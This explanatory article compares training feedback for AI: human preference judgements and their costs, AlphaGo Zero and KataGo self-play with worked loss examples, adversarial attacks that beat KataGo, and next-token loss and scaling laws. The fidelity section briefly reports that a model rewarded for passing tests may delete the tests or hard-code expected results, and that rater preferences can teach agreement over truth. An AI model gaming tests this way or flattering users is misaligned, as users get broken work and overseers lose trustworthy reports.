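# Efficient feedback for training AI: game results, next-token loss and human preference judgements compared

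## What training feedback is and what it costs

Training feedback is any score, label or comparison that developers use to change an AI model. Modern models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training program lets the model produce an output, obtains a score for it, adjusts the parameters so that similar attempts should score a little better, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. Some scores cost almost nothing, while others take an expert an afternoon to produce, and this difference strongly affects which skills developers can train into a model.

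In the board game Go, a program works out the winner from the rules. *Planning in LLMs* recounts that the training of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, counted a win as +1 and a loss as −1. In pre-training, the long first stage of building a language model, a formula compares the model's predictions with the words that come next in an existing text. Neither needs a person to look at the output. But no rule computes whether an answer to a worried patient is helpful or whether it is harmless, so someone has to read the answer and judge it, which takes time.

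### How a score changes a model

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a right answer. Suppose a model has to sort online comments into hateful and acceptable ones, and a person has marked one comment as hateful. The model gives the label "hateful" a probability of 0.30. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label, which here is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. If the model had given the right label a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

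The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step against its slope. In a simple example, a single parameter w sets the probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At p = 0.30, w is about −0.85 and the slope is p − 1, or −0.70. With a step size of 1, w rises by 0.70 to about −0.15, which raises the probability of "hateful" to 0.46 and cuts the loss to 0.77. Real training does the same kind of arithmetic in much smaller steps, over billions of parameters and many examples at once.

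In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies a reward, a number that is higher when things go well, instead of the right answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat can switch the heater on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action, starts out random, so the temperature swings wildly. One complete attempt, such as a night of switching the heater on and off, is called a rollout. The algorithm makes the choices in well-rewarded rollouts more probable, and over many nights the policy settles on heating the room when it is cold and leaving the heater off when it is warm. Because the trainer never labels individual choices as correct,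 the algorithm has to find out by repeated attempts which ones bring the reward, which is one reason reinforcement learning can need so many rollouts.

Language models go through both kinds of training. They process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. As a policy, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In reinforcement learning, Lambert explains, a rollout is usually one prompt with one complete answer, and the whole answer receives a single reward, whatever its length. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that reward derives from people's judgements. The reward may also come from a program that applies a fixed rule, such as checking the final number in a maths problem or running tests on code. These are called verifiable rewards.

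### Cost, information and delay

Kinds of feedback differ in five ways: how much one judgement costs, how much information it contains, how long it takes to arrive, how reusable it is for training other models, and how closely it matches what developers want.

Scoring by a rule costs only the computation. Prices for human judgements vary by two orders of magnitude, partly because the tasks are so different. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid crowd workers to label TikTok comments for hate speech, which is among the simplest kinds of judgement. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), 26 crowd workers rated or ranked AI answers at $18 an hour. Their 6,000 judgements cost about $1,000 in total, which at that rate allows at most 33 seconds for each. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates the cost of having a person compare two summaries, using a Google Cloud price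 list. Lambert's figures are for the preference data that AI developers buy in 2026.

| One judgement | By a person | By a language model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a comment for hate speech | $0.083 | about $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Rate or rank AI answers | about $0.17 | – | *Peering Through Preferences* |
| Compare two summaries (2023 prices) | $0.67 | $0.06 | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
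| State a preference between AI answers (2026) | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | Lambert |

These prices are for work that takes seconds or minutes. Expert judgement of long, difficult outputs costs more. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety research. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert, and training directly on its scores took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. If a human specialist spent half an hour on each research plan, scoring 100,000 plans would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

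One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A predictable answer carries less. The result of a game, or the verdict that answer A is better than answer B, therefore carries at most one bit on average, however long the game or the answers were. Developers sometimes discard some of the information they collect. Lambert notes that in Anthropic's early work on RLHF, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which can carry up to three bits, but the training used only which answer they preferred. A written critique can carry much more information than a mark on a scale. When Ye and Benton trained a model to predict the expert's judgement, it held up much better if it learned from the expert's full written reasoning than from the scores alone.

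Feedback can take anywhere from seconds to years to arrive. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on why some tasks are easier to train than others, Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test in a general population. For human preference data, the wait comes mostly from organising the work. According to Lambert, a small contract, worth around $500,000, typically runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the first batches are largely used to get the instructions right. Buyers who want judgements on maths or code have to book the workers weeks ahead. Wei thinks fast scoring matters because it lets developers make many adjustments to the parameters, each based on a strong signal. Delay does further harm with preference data, because the model may have changed by the time the judgements arrive.

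### Reusable and on-policy feedback

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used a question-answering system to illustrate this difficulty in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. One way to train such a system is to have people write answers to a large set of questions. The answers do not depend on any particular model, so the same set can train this year's model, next year's and a competitor's. But if only the written answer counts as right, the training penalises every other answer, including better ones. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, even when stiff, formulaic language might be clearer or an admission of ignorance more honest. And in a long conversation, users will respond to the system's mistakes with questions that are not in the set.

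The alternative is to have people rate the system's own answers. Ratings can reward a good answer in any style, and they address the system's actual faults, but they go out of date as those faults change. Suppose raters mark down answers that cite invented sources. Training removes most of the invented sources, but the model now gives vague answers instead. The old ratings contain little about vagueness, so people have to rate the new answers. A different model with different faults also needs its own ratings.

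On-policy feedback is feedback on outputs from the current version of the policy. Lambert explains that the term strictly means outputs from the model's exact present state, but people who work with preference data use it more loosely for outputs from the same family of models. He considers on-policy data particularly important for RLHF, though he grants that the need for it "is not well documented". Human-written answers for the earlier, supervised stage don't have to be on-policy, and buying them is less time-sensitive.

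Developers can partly solve this problem by training a second model, a reward model, to predict the ratings and then using it to rate all later answers. However, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model that cannot match human judgement everywhere will learn the best fit for the outputs it was trained on. As the policy changes, it produces different outputs, for which that fit is no longer the best. Even with unlimited ratings of the old outputs, training may never reach the policy that people would rate highest.

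A scoring rule avoids this problem because people can do the slow part in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths competition and a thorough set of test cases for a coding problem. Once these exist, checking any proposed solution is trivial. Each score still applies to one output of one model, but the same key can be used to score every later model's outputs with no further human work. An answer key that took an hour to write can therefore keep providing on-policy feedback long after an hour's worth of ratings has lost its value.

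Wei lists five things that make a task easy to train on: agreement about what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a score that ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Most of these correspond to cost, information, delay and fidelity. He leaves out reusability, but it hardly needs listing for tasks with an answer key, since the same key can be used to train any model. Wei also claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the task can be verified. His main evidence is that AI systems have so far solved most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to score is unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few of the tasks that could contradict his claim.

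### Fidelity

A score that is quick and easy to obtain is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. This is hardly a problem in Go, because developers want the program to win under the rules, and the game result measures that. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it answers questions. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that has had only pre-training. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and a remark about the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. A model with further training on instructions and preferences gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

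Automatic checks can also miss their target. *Training Pipeline*, a set of Calvin University course slides, describes how a model rewarded for passing tests may delete the tests or write the expected results directly into its code. Either way, the model gets the full reward and the user doesn't get a working program. Human judgements come closer to what developers want from an assistant because the judge can notice things that no rule anticipated, but they have faults too. Lambert mentions that raters favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that agree with them even at the expense of the truth. Training can pass these preferences on to the model.

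### Human time and computation

"Efficient" feedback can mean feedback that uses little human time or feedback that uses little computation, and a method that saves one may not save the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as highly intensive in data and computation. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but nobody has to judge the model's predictions one by one. The later stages, which include RLHF, need only moderate computation but a lot of human labour, though artificially generated data has started to reduce that labour.

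Developers can also deliberately use more computation to reduce the number of expert judgements they need. In one of their methods, Ye and Benton had a small model grade short stories instead of the expert. They tried twenty different grading instructions, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and averaged six gradings for each story. All twenty trials could use the same expert scores, so testing more instructions took more computation but no more expert judgements. The whole run used about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly a fiftieth of the number needed to train directly on the expert's scores, but it achieved at most 35 per cent of the improvement.

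## How Go programs learn from a winner computed by the rules

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores points for the area of the board they control, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. The player with more points wins.

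Human players usually agree at the end of a game on which stones are "dead", meaning that their owner couldn't save them if play continued, and remove them before counting. A program that plays millions of games needs a rule that works without any agreement. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a precise version of Go scoring that suits computers. Each player gets one point for every intersection that holds one of their stones or is in an empty area that touches only their stones. Suppose Black ends a game with 185 points and White with 176. White received 7.5 extra points in AlphaGo Zero's matches, which would bring the total to 183.5, so Black would win by 1.5. A computer does this count in a tiny fraction of a second.

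### Self-play and tree search

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its neural network started with random parameters, and all its training examples came from self-play, in which one program plays both sides.

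The network takes in a position s, which consists of the stones on the board, the recent history of the game and the colour to move. It outputs p, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing. It also outputs v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where +1 means a certain win.

AlphaGo Zero doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability in p. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations and keeps statistics on them. During training, one search consisted of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, at each step taking the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely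 tried:

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have already gone through it, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the search tree, the network evaluates it. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, the program scores the board by the rules instead. The program then updates Q and N for every move on the path.

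Because U shrinks as N grows, most simulations go through the moves with the highest Q. The program then converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π, which are proportional to N^(1/τ). For the first 30 moves of a game, the developers set τ to 1, so each move's probability equals its share of the visits. The program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, which adds some variety to the games. After that, τ is close to zero, which gives the most visited move nearly all of the probability.

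### One position worked through

Take an early position in which, to keep the arithmetic short, only three moves are possible, and let c be 1. All the numbers are invented. The network gives the moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the average evaluations stay at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.21 throughout the search. After 100 simulations, A has had 45 visits, B 42 and C 13. Q + U is then 0.25 + 0.50 × 10/46 = 0.36 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.35 for C, so the next simulation goes through B. Over 1,600 simulations, B's slightly better average wins it most of the visits:

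| Move | Network's p | Average Q | Visits | Search target π | p after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 320 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.21 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The program saves the position together with π and plays on. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

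l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If v was 0.20 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64. For the second term, the program multiplies each entry of π by the logarithm of the matching entry of p, adds up the products and reverses the sign, which gives −(0.20 ln 0.50 + 0.75 ln 0.30 + 0.05 ln 0.20), or 1.12. This is the same kind of loss as for the hateful comment earlier, except that the target spreads its weight over several moves instead of putting it all on one right label. In the third term, θ stands for all the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c, a different constant from the one in the search, is 0.0001. This small penalty on large parameters discourages the network from memorising its examples.

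The last column of the table shows one step of gradient descent. The network computes a raw score for each move, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the second term with respect to each raw score is p − π. With a step size of 1, B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.46 and the second term falls from 1.12 to 0.87. It can't fall below 0.69, its value when p and π are the same. The first term pushes v up towards +1. In practice, the step changes parameters that affect every other position too, so each change is much smaller.

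If the player had gone on to lose, z would be −1, the first term would be 1.44, and training would push v down. But the target for the moves would not change, so the network would still learn to prefer B. A game of 200 moves therefore produces one result, which carries at most one bit, and 200 search targets, each of which indicates which moves deserved more probability in one position. A language model that receives a single reward for a whole answer gets no such guidance about individual tokens.

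Training the network to match the search's choices only helps if the search chooses better moves than the network alone. It usually does, because it looks ahead to positions that are easier to judge. In a tournament at the end of the project, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games. The same network without search scored 3,055. As the network improves, it guides a stronger search, which supplies the next round of training targets.

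### The cost and the results

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and produced 4.9 million games. Each move took a search of roughly 0.4 seconds, so if the games averaged 200 moves, a single machine playing them one after another would have needed over 12 years. Scoring the finished boards took almost none of that time. To save time, the program resigned games that looked lost, so z in those games was a prediction of the winner rather than the result of counting the final board. Silver and colleagues still had the program play a tenth of the games to the end, and used them to keep the share of mistaken resignations below 5 per cent.

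The feedback also stayed nearly on-policy. Training drew only on the latest 500,000 games. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55 per cent.

After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11. These results are from 2017, and later programs reached a similar standard with much less computation.

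Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human moves. It predicted 54.3 per cent of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero's network, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitation penalises even moves that are better than the human's, which is the same drawback as in Christiano's question-answering example.

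### KataGo and the owner of every point

AlphaGo Zero's training kept only the +1 from the game that Black won by 185 points to 176. If White had taken one of Black's points, the count would have been 184 to 177, and White's extra 7.5 points would have changed the result to −1. A single misjudged corner can decide a game this close, but z doesn't identify which corner it was.

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, uses more of the information that scoring produces. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes learning in AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, as "highly constrained by data and noise" in predicting the result. KataGo's network is therefore also trained to predict the final score and which player will own each point at the end of the game. These predictions are called auxiliary targets because they play no direct part in choosing moves.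 The ownership labels require no extra work, since the program has to determine who owns each point before it can name a winner. If the network expects Black to hold a corner that White ends up owning, the error and the resulting correction concentrate on that corner.

Wu tested the effect with ablation runs, retraining the program without a particular feature. The ownership and score targets noticeably improved the efficiency of learning, and to his surprise they continued to help beyond the earliest stages. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reports that KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after only 513 GPU-days of training, each equal to one day's work by a V100, a data-centre chip of that period. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The saving can't all be due to ownership, because KataGo also had a better network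 design, hand-made inputs such as a marker for certain capturing sequences, and searches of varying length. But ownership is the clearest case of getting more feedback from a game without more play or any human work. Researchers have since used the ownership predictions for other purposes. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position by how much KataGo's ownership map shifts when extra moves disturb the board.

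### What self-play needs

Go suits this method because its rules provide the simulator that the search needs, one that gives the exact consequences of any move. The program can try 1,600 continuations and undo them all. A doctor can't do that with treatments on a patient. DeepMind's later program MuZero relaxed this requirement by learning its own model of how a game unfolds, though it still needed real games and their results to learn from.

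The rule that decides the winner also has to cover every position in which a game might stop. Human scoring is undefined if play stops before the borders between territories are settled, and randomly initialised programs often stop that early. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which covers every position, but used Chinese rules for the matches.

Finally, the opponent has to be about as strong as the learner. A beginner who only plays champions loses every game, so the results contain no information about which of the beginner's moves were better. Self-play keeps the two sides evenly matched automatically. When Wang and colleagues trained a new network against KataGo instead of against itself, they had to match the strengths by hand, starting with an early, weak version of KataGo and moving to stronger versions whenever the new network's win rate passed a threshold.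 KataGo's auxiliary targets also helped, because the network could learn which side ended up owning each point even from games it lost.

Chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, meet the same conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extends the method to both games and scores a draw as 0.

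### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

An exact result corrects the network only on the kinds of position that come up in its games. To find positions that self-play had missed, Wang and colleagues trained adversaries, programs meant only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, which let its search predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Like any Go player, it could only place stones or pass.

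The first adversary exploited the scoring rule. It claimed one corner and left some stones inside the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Most human players would call the scattered stones dead and give KataGo the win, but under Tromp-Taylor rules those stones kept the surrounding territory from counting for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo had trained under the same rules, so these were real losses by the measure that its training rewarded. Once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

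They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and its wins are harder to dismiss. It leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, at which Wang and colleagues consider KataGo much stronger than any human player. The adversary otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs beat it.

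More search helps KataGo, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when using ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. The search evaluates future positions with the same network, so the network's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups affects the search at every depth until it reaches the capture.

A person can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone.

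The rules scored all these games correctly. KataGo's weakness came from its training games, in which its opponent played the same way it did and so hardly ever set this trap. To correct this, from December 2022 KataGo's training run started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Nobody had to label the right moves, because KataGo could learn them from the game results. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo searching only 32 simulations per move.

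New adversaries soon defeated the defences again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences of their own. Wang and colleagues ran the first three tests in this table, and Tseng and colleagues ran the rest.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Simulations per move by the program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
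| KataGo, 2022 | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | original cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more of them | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
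| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | new cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | new cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Go program with a transformer network | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack is the only entry that isn't cyclic. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but it can't, because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under that rule and its inputs mark the moves the rule forbids.

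In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to resist the adversary. By the end, KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds in most games. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on the defended program, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 simulations per move. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 simulations, which suggests that the defence made attacks that use little computation harder, at least against a program with time to search. The ninth-round adversary still won 42 per cent when KataGo searched far more simulations per move, but training it took about a quarter of the computation spent on the defended program.

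To a person, these attacks differ only slightly. The stones inside the ring have a different shape, or the ring is longer, and the right defence is about equally easy each time. KataGo seems to have learned each variant separately without learning the general idea of a ring that needs protecting, which a human beginner can pick up from a short explanation. Teaching defence by example therefore takes a lot of computation, even though the rules score each example automatically. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

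Wu had suggested another cause, the convolutional network. This design combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and might have learned a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The cyclic attack beat it as well. They think self-play is a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself gets little incentive to explore strategies that neither side uses. They didn't test this directly, and they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. Training against a varied population of opponents would be the obvious way to test the self-play explanation, though it would take more computation.

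Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play programs for poker and other small games are brittle when an attacker removes some of their available moves, and that longer training doesn't restore their performance. This is weaker evidence about what self-play misses in an ordinary game, because the attacker takes away moves the rules would normally allow, while the Go adversaries won by playing legal moves.

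## How next-token loss scores a language model against existing text

In pre-training, a language model is scored on text that already exists. Each token in the text is the right answer for what follows the tokens before it, and next-token loss measures how far the model's predictions fell short of giving those answers a probability of 1. This requires no simulator, whereas a Go program learning through self-play needs one and has to finish a game before the rules can score it.

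### One training step

Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, builds up the loss from the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". For simplicity, each word is one token, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. After "The quick brown fox", the model computes a raw score a for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1:

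pⱼ = e^(aⱼ) / Σ e^(aᵢ)

Suppose the model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.40, "runs" 0.25 and "is" 0.15, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over all other tokens. The text continues with "jumps", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.40, about 0.92.

The model makes a prediction like this at every position, and multiplying the nine probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence. The product is tiny. If every token had the same probability, 1/32,000, it would be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴¹. Logarithms turn the product into a sum of manageable numbers, here nine times 10.37:

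loss = −Σ log p(token at position t | all tokens before t)

Training programs usually average this over all the tokens in a batch of passages.

If the token that followed is number k, the loss at that position is −aₖ + log Σ e^(aᵢ). Its slope with respect to any score aⱼ is pⱼ − 1 if j = k, and pⱼ otherwise. The gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the observed result (1 for the token that followed, 0 for every other), which has the same form as AlphaGo Zero's p − π. In the example it is −0.60 for "jumps", +0.25 for "runs", +0.15 for "is" and +0.20 in total for the rest. A step against the gradient raises the score of "jumps" and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's probability. The training program then uses the chain rule to calculate a slope for every parameter in the network from these slopes.

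The transformer, the network design behind most large language models, makes the predictions for all positions in parallel, because the text already supplies the earlier tokens that each prediction needs. A mask stops each position from using any token to its right, so the prediction after "fox" can't draw on "jumps". OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*), so one pass over a sequence scores about 4,096 predictions. A rollout in reinforcement learning has to proceed token by token, because the model is writing the answer itself and each token depends on the one it has just produced.

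Almost all the computation goes into running the model. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that a model with N parameters needs 2N arithmetic operations per token to make the prediction and 4N to compute the gradient. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the logarithms add a negligible amount. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports the cost of training one modest model. Training took about 250,000 hours of GPU time in total (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains most models), at an assumed €2 an hour. Pre-training accounted for 235,000 of those hours, or €470,000, and the fine-tuning stages at the end for only 4,000 hours.

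### Cross-entropy, entropy and KL divergence

Most passages could continue in more than one way. Suppose that only three tokens can follow a certain passage, that people who write it continue with them 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let p stand for the true probabilities and q for the model's. The model's average loss over many such texts is the cross-entropy:

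H(p, q) = −Σ p log q

Subtracting Σ p log p and adding it back splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from text to model, the extra loss that comes from the model's wrong probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, all three quantities are in bits:

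| Token | True p | Model q | Entropy: −p log₂ p | Cross-entropy: −p log₂ q | KL: p log₂(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3602 | 0.7000 | 0.3398 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4644 | 0.3474 | −0.1170 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3322 | 0.2322 | −0.1000 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.1568 | 1.2796 | 0.1228 |

The entropy is 1.157 bits, the cross-entropy 1.280 and the KL divergence 0.123. Single entries in the last column can be negative, when the model gives a token a higher probability than the true one, but the column's total can't. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, proves this with Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. So Σ p log(q/p) is at most log Σ p(q/p) = log Σ q = log 1 = 0. The KL divergence is the negative of this sum, so it is at least zero, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. Even a perfect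 model would therefore have an average loss of 1.157 bits on this passage.

KL divergence depends on the order of p and q, so swapping them in the example gives 0.133 bits instead. RLHF also uses a KL divergence, but to measure how far the policy has moved from an earlier version of the model.

### What training can observe

At each position, the training program has only one token, not the true proportions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss is 1.00 bit if that token is A, 1.74 if it is B and 2.32 if it is C. Over a thousand occurrences, the average would be close to 1.280. The slopes likewise average to about q − p, which is −0.2 for A and +0.1 for B and C, so the combined effect of texts that each push the model towards a single token is to push it towards the true proportions. Since the entropy doesn't depend on the model's parameters, any fall in the cross-entropy is an equal fall in the KL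 divergence, and training can therefore minimise the KL divergence even though nobody can measure it.

An average loss of 1.280 bits could be the sum of an entropy of 1.157 bits and a KL divergence of 0.123 bits, or it could be an entropy of 1.280 bits with a perfect model. Telling these cases apart requires the entropy, which nobody knows for real text. Counting how often each continuation follows a passage doesn't reveal it, because nearly every passage longer than a few words occurs only once.

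Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text to put bounds on the entropy of English. He thought that the entropy per character levels off once the reader has about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the game with four language models. A model's average loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, because the KL divergence is never negative. On web text, this bound kept falling as the context grew to around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, while on poetry it seemed to level off. They consider the web results consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character approaches zero in very long texts, though the fall is much slower than earlier data suggested.

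Data compression gives the same kind of bound, because a program can store a token in about −log₂ q bits if it can use the model's predictions to decode it. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), transformer-based methods compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for the common program gzip. Compressing text to a given size shows that it can be made that small, but a better compressor might make it smaller.

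Recent work has to assume a value for the lowest possible loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of published models to a working figure of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model in that comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, which would leave 0.044 bits per byte to gain if the working figure is right. The paper also tries 0.638 as the lowest possible loss, which would leave nothing to gain.

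### Scaling laws and the irreducible loss

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they train many small ones first and fit a formula to the results. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens as:

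L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69, in natural-logarithm units per token, is the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues write that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. Together, these two terms estimate the KL divergence.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Most of the loss that could still be removed was in the data term, 0.251. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their method by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly the same computation as Gopher. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. As predicted, Chinchilla had a lower loss than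 Gopher, on every part of a large test collection. It also scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher.

Minimising L while holding 6ND constant gives the best split of a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and notes that when the two exponents are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, was trained on 11 trillion tokens, about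 6,500 per parameter.

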